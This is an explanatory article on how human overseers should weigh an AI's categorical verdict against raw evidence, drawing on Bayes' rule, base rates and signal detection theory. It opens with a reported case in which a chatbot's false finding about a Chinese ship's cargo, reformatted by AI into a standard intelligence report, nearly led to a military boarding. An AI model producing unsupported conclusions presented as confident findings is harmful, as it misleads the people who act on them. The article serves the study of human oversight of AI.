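# When Overseers Should Overrule an AI's Label: Weighing Model Verdicts Against Raw Evidence

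## The label, the evidence and the person who decides

Many AI systems report their findings as a category. A program that reads X-rays marks one "abnormal", a moderation system marks a post as a "violation", and a fact-checking model marks a summary "inaccurate". Often a person then has to accept the verdict, reject it or act on it, and can still look at the X-ray, the post or the summary. Eventually the verdict and the evidence will seem to disagree. How the person should respond is a central question in the human oversight of AI, and operators of alarms and early-warning computers faced it decades ago.

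### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake began with an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

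The report's author was an analyst at Special Operations Command. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest (the list of goods on board) into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

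Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints CNN's account that armed personnel were getting ready to board and military planes were in the air. Officials examined the report closely only just before the operation, and found that a chatbot had supplied its central claim. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

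CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the AI or what led officials to the error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* treats the mistake as a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made its conclusion up, but the chatbot could also have misread an ambiguous entry. The difference matters a lot to a reviewer, who may spot an invention as soon as they open the manifest but can check a plausible misreading and still miss the error. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command answered CNN's questions.

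Still, the outline is clear enough to define some terms. The label is the AI's categorical verdict, with or without a stated confidence. Here it was "nuclear weapons components". The raw evidence is the primary data on the case that a person can inspect, here the manifest intelligence and the intercepts. The overseer is whoever must accept, reject or act on the label. This case had several, starting with the analyst, who had access to both the chatbot's answer and the underlying intelligence. The commanders came later and had a document formatted like any other, which, according to The Maritime Executive, they treated as accurate. Officials discovered that an AI had produced the finding only when they went back over the report, so it seems the commanders lacked a fact that any overseer needs to weigh an AI's label properly.

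People took part at every stage, so the incident would have satisfied most requirements for a "human in the loop". *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's own principles already make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment over AI. But that principle doesn't specify what they should check, and CNN found, according to Schuler, that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what an AI produces.

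Raw evidence can mislead too. On the first day of the same war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating says the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, the command-and-control system Palantir makes for the Pentagon, though Maven's exact role in the strike is still in question. If so, anyone who checked the target against the same data would have found that they matched. Inspecting the evidence therefore includes asking how old it is and where it came from.

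### What a category leaves out

People categorize data in order to discard some of it, since a commander cannot read every intercept. This causes problems when the decision depends on the discarded information.

Uncertainty is usually the first thing lost when a system reduces evidence to a label. The label can be the same whether the system puts the probability of a conclusion at just over 50% or close to 100%. Unless a confidence figure comes with the label, the overseer can't tell a close call from a clear one, and will probably read both as clear.

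The phrase "nuclear weapons components" also leaves out the alternative explanations. CNN has not reported what the manifest listed, but suppose that one line was for vacuum pumps, which are used in enriching uranium but also in food packaging and many ordinary factories. If an analyst writes "vacuum pumps, possibly for enrichment, more likely industrial", the reader knows both explanations and can think of ways to decide between them, such as finding out who ordered the pumps.

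The chatbot's answer also obscured its sources. It drew on open-source material and secret intercepts, which differ in how far they should be trusted and how easily they can be checked. Because the answer merged them into a single finding, a reader could not see which of them supported the conclusion, or whether the inference rested on one doubtful item. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers always left out the uncertainty and the origin of their data. In her view AI makes it easier to be confident, with "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

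The second use of AI, for formatting, also made matters worse. It added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the document look like the product of a process that readers had learned to trust. In an ordinary intelligence report, the format is some evidence of care, because a person had to do some work to fill it in. An AI can fill it in for any claim, so the format is no longer evidence of care when an AI has done the formatting.

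People also lose details when they retell a story. In CNN's text, the analyst wrote the report, and other officials discovered that AI had generated it. In the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the analyst makes that discovery. A reader with only the shorter version could not have known that a light rewording had changed who caught the error.

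### Measuring a system's labels

How much attention a label deserves depends on the record of the system that issued it. A few terms describe such records, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A port uses an AI system to label each of 1,000 containers "suspicious" or "clear". Inspectors then open every container, so the correct label for each is known.

| | Contraband inside | No contraband | Total |
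|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| "Clear" | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. Here it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system labels positive. The system flagged 18 of the 20 containers with contraband, so its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system labels negative. It passed 931 of the 980 harmless containers, so its specificity is 95%.

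A miss is a true case with a negative label, like the 2 smuggled loads that went through as "clear". A false alarm is a non-case with a positive label, like the 49 harmless containers that the system flagged. The label on the Chinese ship was a false alarm, assuming CNN's sources are right.

A system is well calibrated if the confidence it attaches to its labels matches how often they are correct. If a well-calibrated system labels 200 containers with 80% confidence, about 160 of those labels will be correct; if only 120 are, the system is overconfident. A well-calibrated system can still be useless. One that labelled every container "clear" with 98% confidence would be perfectly calibrated at this port but would never find anything.

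The same useless system would also be right 98% of the time, so a single accuracy or error figure is a poor guide. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to pick out Hamas targets in Gaza, and gives its errors as up to 10%. An overseer needs to know whether that means 10% of the people Lavender marked or 10% of all its verdicts. If it means all verdicts, and only a small share of the people assessed belonged to Hamas, most of those marked could have been civilians.

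For the ship, even a crude figure of this kind would have been hard to get. The port's system does the same job a thousand times, so somebody can count the results. A general-purpose chatbot answering a one-off question about a manifest has no such record unless someone has tested it on many manifests whose cargo was known. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. That was a reason for caution, though too vague to put a number on. The base rate was another reason, since very few merchant ships can be carrying parts for nuclear weapons.

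### Two ways to fail

An overseer who follows a wrong label when the evidence against it is in plain view is over-relying on the AI. The analyst's handling of the manifest looks like a case of this, if the intelligence did contradict the chatbot. According to *+972 Magazine*, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender in the early days of the Gaza war. People tend to give automated output more weight than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites work at the Wharton business school in which users relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

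An overseer can also overrule a correct label after misreading the evidence, which is under-reliance. In the ship example, this would happen if the chatbot were right that the cargo was meant for a weapons programme, but an officer glanced at the manifest, saw what looked like ordinary industrial goods and called off the operation. The officer would have followed good practice by looking at the raw evidence, but misread it. This failure gets less attention, partly because it is harder to detect. Everyone learns of the mistake when a boarding party finds harmless cargo, but nobody searches a ship that an officer has cleared.

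Whether an overruling was justified depends on what the overseer knew at the time and how good that evidence was, not on how it turned out. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer detected what appeared to be an American missile launch. The officer Stanislav Petrov believed the alarm was false and decided not to alert his superiors. He was right, and some people credit him with saving the world. Keating suggests that he is the sort of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. But if the missiles had been real, the same decision would have been remembered as a catastrophic failure to heed a warning.

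In 2026, overseers often cannot rely on their own reading of the evidence, because the AI is the better judge on a growing range of tasks. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the overseer, working alone, is right in 85, and that both are wrong in 3 of the cases. They will then disagree in 14 cases, with the overseer wrong in 12 and the system wrong in 2. An overseer who always follows his or her own reading will correct 2 errors and introduce 12. An overseer who never overrules the system will do better, with 95 right, but will miss the 2 errors he or she could have caught and add nothing except delay. To be useful, an overseer has to tell those 2 cases from the other 12, and disagreement alone doesn't help because it occurs in all 14.

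If the two accuracy figures were swapped, the advice would reverse. Which figures apply depends on the task, often in ways that are hard to guess. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". Leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to reason about physical space. Models have improved a good deal since the report came out in February, so the specific weaknesses may have changed. But an overseer still cannot infer from a system's strong performance on one task that it is reliable on another. For example, a chatbot might summarise a hundred intercepts better than any analyst and still make a mistake on one line of a manifest.

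### The steps of the task

Before any case arrives, someone has to establish how common the condition is and how often the system misses it or raises a false alarm. They then have to work out from this how far a given label should shift a belief, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. In each case, the overseer weighs what the manifest or scan shows against the label, and needs some reason to think that this is one of the 2 disagreements rather than one of the 12.

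How well anyone can do that depends on which evidence the review gives the overseer, whether it comes before or after the label, and which cases a person sees at all. The commanders in the ship case got a finished document and very little time. The last step is to test whether the review works, because people can sign a form without looking at the evidence. A test for the commanders might have been to give them a false report in the familiar format during an exercise and note whether anyone asked to see the manifest.

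## Working out what a label is worth

The port's AI had a sensitivity of 90%, but only 18 of the 67 containers it marked "suspicious" held contraband. An inspector facing a flagged container should therefore have put the chance of contraband at 27%. This is much lower than 90% because few containers held contraband in the first place. Bayes' rule shows how to account for this low base rate.

### From label to probability

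The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the overseer sees the label, and they follow from the base rate if the overseer knows nothing else about the case. The posterior odds take the label into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the label is when the condition is present than when it is absent.

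A system's record supplies both of the probabilities in that ratio. The system labels true cases positive at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and non-cases positive at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. For negative labels the two rates are 1 minus the sensitivity (the misses) and the specificity. Therefore:

likelihood ratio of a positive label = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a negative label = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

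This works because the odds that a positive label is right equal the number of correct positive labels divided by the number of false alarms. Among N cases with a base rate of p, the system will produce N × p × sensitivity correct positive labels and N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) false alarms. When we divide the first by the second, N cancels out, which leaves the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

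Suppose an AI labels recordings of heart sounds "abnormal" or "normal" with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 89%, the accuracy stated for the AI in one study of heart-sound diagnosis. Its positive likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.11, or about 8.8. Its negative likelihood ratio is 0.03/0.89, or about 0.034, so the label "normal" divides the odds of an abnormality by about 30.

The label "abnormal" multiplies the odds of an abnormality by 8.8. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have an abnormality, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the label raises them to 8.8 to 1, a probability of 90%. In a general practice with a base rate of 10%, the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 8.8 to 9, a probability of 49%. In a screening programme with a base rate of 2%, they go from 1 to 49 up to 8.8 to 49, a probability of 15%. So even if the recording and label are identical, a doctor who hasn't yet listened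 to the recording has more reason to doubt the label in the screening programme, where it is probably wrong, than in the clinic, where it is usually right.

A positive label from this system is more likely right than wrong only if the base rate is above about 10%. Some of the misconduct that AI monitors look for in other AI systems may be very rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of this system's positive labels would be correct.

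The label "normal", by contrast, is more reliable in the screening programme than in the clinic. The chance that a patient labelled "normal" has an abnormality is 3% in the clinic and less than 0.1% in the screening programme. A screening doctor therefore has good reason to check every "abnormal" and much less reason to check a "normal", although both labels come from the same system with the same overall record.

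### Counting cases instead

Many people find the same calculation easier with whole numbers of cases. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argue for counts of the kind a person would collect by watching cases come in one after another. Psychologists now call these natural frequencies. Here are the heart-sound results for 1,000 recordings at each base rate, rounded to whole cases:

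| Base rate | Abnormal recordings | Correctly labelled "abnormal" | False alarms | Share of "abnormal" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 485 | 55 | 485 of 540, or 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 of 196, or 49% |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | 108 | 19 of 127, or 15% |

The table also shows why. As the condition gets rarer, the system has fewer true cases to find and more healthy people to flag by mistake. At 2%, even a small error rate among 980 healthy people produces more false alarms than there are true detections among the 20 sick ones.

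Gigerenzer and Hoffrage illustrate the advantage with a physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her career. Ten had a certain disease, and 8 of those showed a symptom. Of the other 990, 95 also showed the symptom. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to see that the chance of disease is 8 in 103. She can ignore the base rate because her counts already include it.

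An overseer can do the same. If a practice follows up its last 200 "abnormal" labels and finds that 98 were right, it knows what the label is worth there without any formula. (To learn about misses, it would also have to follow up some patients with "normal" labels.)

But the counts have to come from cases as they naturally arrive. Suppose a developer tests the system on 100 abnormal recordings and 100 normal ones, and it labels 97 of the first group and 11 of the second "abnormal". In that test, 97 of the 108 "abnormal" labels, or 90%, are right. These counts are not natural frequencies, because the developer chose how many abnormal recordings to include. The 90% describes a population in which half the people have an abnormality, and a practice with a base rate of 10% would be wrong to use that figure.

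### Correcting a stated confidence

The likelihood ratio of 8.8 is an average over every recording the system calls abnormal, from loud murmurs to barely audible ones. A confidence figure can separate clear cases from borderline ones, but it often contains a hidden base rate.

Suppose developers tune the heart-sound system on recordings of which half are abnormal, and it is well calibrated on them. A general practice where 5% of patients have an abnormality then installs it. Recordings like those it called "abnormal" with 90% confidence during tuning still get 90% there.

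A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds during tuning were 1 to 1, so the recording must have contributed a likelihood ratio of 9. In the practice, the prior odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%, so a patient for whom the doctor's screen shows "90%" probably has a healthy heart.

The general correction is:

corrected odds = stated odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

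You can use this formula without knowing the likelihood ratio, which stays the same when the base rate changes and so cancels out. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) used this cancellation in *On the Psychology of Prediction* to work out how far a change in base rate should have moved their subjects' answers.

For the label "normal", the correction raises the confidence. If the system gives 90% confidence that a heart is normal, the figure in the practice should be over 99%. A doctor who uses the displayed confidence uncorrected will therefore trust "abnormal" too much and "normal" too little.

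The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, so abnormal and healthy hearts must each sound the same in the practice as they did in the tuning data. That assumption can easily fail. If the tuning data came from a hospital, the abnormal recordings may include many patients with advanced disease, whereas cases in a general practice are milder and harder to hear. A cheaper microphone or a noisy room could add false alarms. In either case the likelihood ratio has changed too, and adjusting only for the base rate will give a number that looks precise but is wrong.

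The practice also needs at least a rough estimate of its own base rate. If it knows only that the rate is between 3% and 8%, the corrected confidence is between 22% and 44%. That range is wide, but all of it is far below 90%, so it would still be useful to a doctor. A sample of local patients with known diagnoses would be better than the formula, because the practice could also use it to check whether the recordings differ in other ways.

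### How well people use base rates

Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people make this kind of adjustment without help. They told 85 subjects that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer.

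The average estimate was 50% in the group with few engineers and 55% in the group with many. The difference should have been much larger, because the two sets of prior odds differ by a factor of 5.44. A description that justified an estimate of 50% in the first group justified about 84% in the second.

One description, of a capable and well-liked man called Dick, contained nothing that pointed to either profession. The right answers were therefore 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. When the subjects had no description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. They understood the base rate but mostly ignored it when given a description, even an uninformative one.

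In another experiment, participants read sketches of schoolboys and ranked the fields that each boy might later study. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions from such sketches were right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices (56%, compared with 70%), but its rankings were no closer to the popularity of each field. If overseers behave similarly, a notice that an AI is unreliable will make them less sure of its label without making them think about how rare the condition is.

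Doctors made the same mistake with medical tests. Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys (1978) asked 60 students and physicians at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Only 18% of them gave the expected answer, about 2%, and the most common answer was 95%. (The question was slightly unfair, since it didn't mention the test's sensitivity. The expected answer assumes that the test never misses.)

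Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians interpret mammograms. In the version of his problem that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage use, 1% of the women have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also flags about 9.6% of healthy women. The likelihood ratio is 8.3, close to that of the heart-sound system, and the chance of cancer after a positive result is 7.8%. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated this chance at between 70% and 80%. The sample was informal, so the exact share means little, but such a large error by nearly everyone is hard to dismiss. The physicians seem to have reported something close to the test's 80% sensitivity.

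Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that the percentages were partly to blame. They gave 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule, 15 problems including the mammogram one. Each student worked through every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with natural frequencies. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if the answer was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. With the standard set of figures, students solved 16% of the problems as probabilities and 46% as natural frequencies.

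That is a large improvement from a change of wording, though more than half of the attempts still failed. The usual benefit is probably smaller. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Likelihood ratios also appear to be harder for readers than natural frequencies. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 22% answered correctly with odds and ratios and 36% with natural frequencies.

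Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold the fallacy. He reviewed the experiments and found that people almost always use base rates to some degree. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is about frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. Even in the engineer–lawyer experiment, the small difference between the groups was statistically significant. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated that experiment and pointed out that it makes sense only if subjects see the descriptions as a random sample.

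Koehler also questioned whether the textbook answer is always right. In the heart-sound example, the general practice's 10% is the wrong prior for a 70-year-old who arrives short of breath. A doctor who puts that patient's chance of an abnormality well above 49% after seeing the label may have a better estimate than the formula gives, but an experimenter who scored the doctor against 49% would wrongly count this as an error.

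A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), described Koehler's critique as persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Koehler responded in *Issues for the next generation of base rate research* that the commentators agreed on dropping simple claims about a general fallacy. He argued that it was more useful to find out when people give base rates more or less weight.

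That seems right, so people will probably neglect a base rate they read as a percentage in a manual and do better with one they have learned from their own cases. But an overseer who reviews only the cases an AI has flagged doesn't see a natural sample. In the screening programme, a doctor who reviewed only flagged recordings would find an abnormality in 15% of them and could easily come to think the condition is common.

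### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

Some researchers now use base-rate neglect to explain why people follow AI systems too readily. In the 2025 workshop paper *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues treat the AI's suggestion as ordinary evidence, which the user should combine with the prior probability using Bayes' rule. On their account, users over-rely on the AI when they leave out the prior.

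They describe two ways to make this mistake. A user may implicitly assume that the two answers start out equally likely. In the screening programme, that user would be 90% confident in an "abnormal" label. Or the user may confuse the chance of the label given the condition with the chance of the condition given the label, and so take the sensitivity, 97%, as their confidence. The correct figure is 15%, so either mistake would be enough to make an overseer accept most false alarms.

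As a remedy, Mikhaylova and colleagues designed an interface that first asks users for their own verdict and how probable they think it is. It then shows the AI's prediction, sensitivity and false positive rate, and calculates the posterior probability. Users can move a slider to see how the answer would change with a different prior. The paper reports no test with users.

One weakness of the design is that it shows users the case, including the image or data that the AI will analyse, before it asks for their "prior". A doctor who hears a murmur might enter 60%, and the interface would multiply those odds by 8.8 and display 93%. This is correct only if the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated, but they may well make the same mistake because both are judging the same recording. It would be safer to ask for the prior before the user hears the recording.

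In their longer paper, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2026), Mikhaylova and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment on forensic decisions. They concluded that this kind of biased reasoning can vary from case to case, rather than being a fixed trait of certain people. If that holds up, screening out gullible reviewers would not help much, because the same person may weigh one label sensibly and accept the next uncritically. A reanalysis can show that the judgments fit the pattern of base-rate neglect, but other habits, such as deferring to the machine, could produce similar answers.

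They also argue that making an AI more accurate may worsen over-reliance if nothing else changes. For example, if the heart-sound system's sensitivity rose from 97% to 99%, an "abnormal" label in the screening programme would still be right only about 15% of the time, but a user who mistakes sensitivity for the chance that the label is right would become more confident in it. If sensitivity and specificity both rose to 99%, the label would be right 67% of the time, and the user's confidence would be much closer to the label's actual reliability.

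von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, ran an experiment with 46 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read lists of symptoms and decided whether each fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as extremely common and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their minds. They did this 60 times with an AI that had learned from equal numbers of the three diseases, and 60 times with one whose training data was about 90% dengue. For both systems, the researchers selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses.

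Participants mostly disregarded the second, dengue-heavy system, which they would probably have followed if they simply ignored base rates. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, participants switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced system, but only 12% with the dengue-heavy one. They also kept a correct answer against wrong advice 75% of the time with the dengue-heavy system, compared with 58% with the balanced one. The main result was therefore under-reliance, perhaps because so many dengue diagnoses looked absurd to people who had just read that dengue was rare.

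The dengue-heavy system still doubled the odds of a dengue answer after advice, and participants gradually chose dengue more often even before they saw the AI's view. von Felten and colleagues interpret this as a biased AI amplifying people's neglect of base rates. They treat these analyses as exploratory because they changed the method after registering the study, and they accept that anchoring (staying too close to an answer or number already seen) could explain part of the pattern. At the start, participants showed little sign of neglecting dengue's rarity, though they chose influenza about as often as the common cold.

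A deeper problem with the interpretation is that the cases in the experiment did not follow the base rates in the instructions. Dengue was as common as the other diseases in the balanced set and more common in the other set. A participant who held firmly to "dengue is very rare" would have given many wrong answers. It is hard to call a rise in dengue answers a failure to respect the base rate when the instructions and the cases gave contradictory base rates. Koehler made much the same complaint about the older studies.

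The study's main limitation is the narrow range of conditions it tested. Its 46 participants were enough to detect the drop in correct switching, because the drop was large and each person made 120 pairs of decisions. The result is good evidence that these users treated these two systems very differently. But the study compared only one system of each kind, on 60 selected cases each, with lay users and an AI that was wrong half the time. More lay participants would not show whether radiologists would react the same way to a system that is right 95% of the time.

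A more direct test could follow the design of the engineer–lawyer experiment. Doctors would review the same "abnormal" labels from the heart-sound system, with the same stated sensitivity and specificity. Beforehand, half would learn that the patients come from a clinic where 50% have an abnormality, and the other half that they come from a screening programme where 2% do. Doctors who use the base rate should put the average chance of an abnormality near 90% in the first group and 15% in the second. If both groups answer around 90%, base-rate neglect would be a good explanation for their over-reliance on the labels.

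## Setting the threshold behind the label

A system that labels heart sounds "abnormal" or "normal" usually computes a score for each recording and labels the recording "abnormal" if the score is above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how the system's errors divide between misses and false alarms. Moving the threshold changes how much evidence a label provides, even though the overseer sees the same word. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes this choice.

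### Two overlapping groups of scores

Suppose the port buys a cheaper scanner that scores how suspicious each container's contents look. Harmless containers score 0 on average, and containers with contraband score 2. Within each group, the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because some machine parts look like weapons and some smugglers hide contraband well. No threshold can therefore separate the groups completely.

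The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"), and here it is 2. It measures how well the scanner separates the two groups and doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

With a threshold of 1, halfway between the averages, the scanner flags 84% of the containers with contraband (the hit rate in signal detection theory, also called sensitivity) and 16% of the harmless ones. The label "suspicious" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5.3.

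Like the heart-sound AI's 8.8, this is an average. The likelihood ratio of a single score x is the height of the contraband curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve, which for this scanner equals e^(2x − 2). A container that scores 1.1 has a ratio of 1.2, so the scan provides almost no evidence. One that scores 3 has a ratio of 55. At a base rate of 2%, the chance of contraband is about 2% in the first container and 53% in the second, but both get the same label, and an overseer who saw only the label would estimate 10% for each. Containers that score 0.9 and 1.1 get opposite labels on almost identical evidence.

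Raising the threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. This scanner's curve runs through 50% hits with 2% false alarms, 84% with 16%, and 98% with 50%. Changing the threshold only moves the scanner along its curve, so to get more hits without more false alarms, the port needs a scanner with a larger d′.

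A chatbot that answers "violation" or "no violation" may show no score, but its hits and false alarms still reveal roughly where its threshold is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and c, the criterion, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two groups. A positive c means that the system is conservative and flags less readily. The port's original system, with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, has a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.2. The heart-sound AI, with 97% and 11%, has a d′ of 3.1 and a c of −0.3. So the two are about equally good at telling cases apart, and differ mainly in how readily they give the positive label. Someone who compared only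 their sensitivities would think the heart-sound AI much better. (The formulas assume normal curves of equal width, which real scores may not follow.)

### Choosing the threshold

The port should flag a container when the expected cost of passing it exceeds the expected cost of a needless search. This is true when the odds of contraband are greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, the port should therefore flag every container whose likelihood ratio is above

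critical ratio = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a more general version that also counts the value of correct verdicts. With a base rate of 2%, and misses 20 times as costly as false alarms, the critical ratio is 49/20, or 2.45. The scanner's scores reach that ratio at 1 + ln(2.45)/2, so the best threshold is about 1.45. The table compares this threshold with three others for 1,000 containers, 20 of which hold contraband, with the cost of one false alarm set at 1.

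| Threshold | Hit rate | Contraband missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Total cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 1.3 | 302 | 6% | 330 |
| 1 | 84% | 3.2 | 156 | 10% | 220 |
| 1.45 | 71% | 5.8 | 72 | 16% | 190 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 22 | 31% | 220 |

Even at the best threshold, five in six flagged containers hold no contraband. A container exactly on the threshold has less than a 5% chance of holding any, but the port is still right to flag it because missing contraband is so expensive. "Suspicious" therefore means "worth opening", and an inspector who takes it to mean "probably contains contraband" will soon conclude that the scanner is broken.

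The developer cannot learn from the data how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that is a judgement about harm. If the port thought a miss only 5 times as bad, the best threshold would be about 2.1. An overseer who doesn't know which ratio the developer assumed can't tell whether a positive label means "likely" or "possible, and serious if true".

Moving the threshold doesn't help much when a condition is very rare. If only 1 container in 1,000 held contraband and the costs stayed the same, the best threshold would be almost 3, and the scanner would miss 83% of the contraband.

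The formula also assumes that the label is the final decision. If an inspector first looks at each flagged scan, a false alarm may take two minutes to dismiss instead of requiring a full search, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the port then has to consider how inspectors will respond to the extra flags.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer proposed a distinction between two kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance means acting on an alarm. Reliance, which has a narrower sense here than in "over-reliance", means carrying on as if all is well when there is no alarm. An inspector complies by opening flagged containers and relies by letting the "clear" ones through.

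Ideally, compliance depends only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often the absence of an alarm is right. Changing the threshold moves these two rates in opposite directions. If the port lowers it from 2 to 1, the share of flags that are right falls from 31% to 10%, while the chance of contraband in a container labeled "clear" falls from 1% to 0.4%. A well-informed inspector would then trust flags less and "clear" labels more.

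Real operators don't fully separate the two. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Others had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

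With the false-alarm-prone aid, students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. Their sensitivity in detecting failures (d′) was 2.0, compared with 3.0 for students who had no aid. With the miss-prone aid, d′ was 2.6, which was not significantly different from the score without an aid. Students with this aid checked the gauge so closely that they accepted only 5% of its misses.

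False alarms also appeared to reduce reliance. Even before any alarm sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with a perfect alarm, as if they were watching the gauge themselves. They didn't need to, because this aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are not independent. However, the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students may instead have read the gauge early because they expected to need it.

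People often respond slowly to alarms that are usually false, or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. At the port, this effect could easily undo the benefit of the best threshold. If inspectors using that threshold got tired of false alarms and opened only half of the flagged containers, chosen at random, they would find 35% of the contraband, compared with 50% if they used a threshold of 2 and opened every flagged container.

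In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed an alarm and its operator as one detection system with two stages. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that Sorkin and Woods showed the pair may outperform the operator alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

However, Wickens and Colcombe's own results favour a moderately low threshold. Student pilots did a steering task while a traffic display warned of possible collisions. In one experiment the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft, and in another it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they steered better and were more accurate. Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with this kind of display, reports instead that alerts with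 more false alarms made steering worse. The evidence doesn't settle how many false alarms are too many, but 72% of the alarms in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment were right, compared with 56% in the study by Dixon and colleagues, so some extra false alarms may be tolerable if most alarms are still true.

### How far overseers should shift their own threshold

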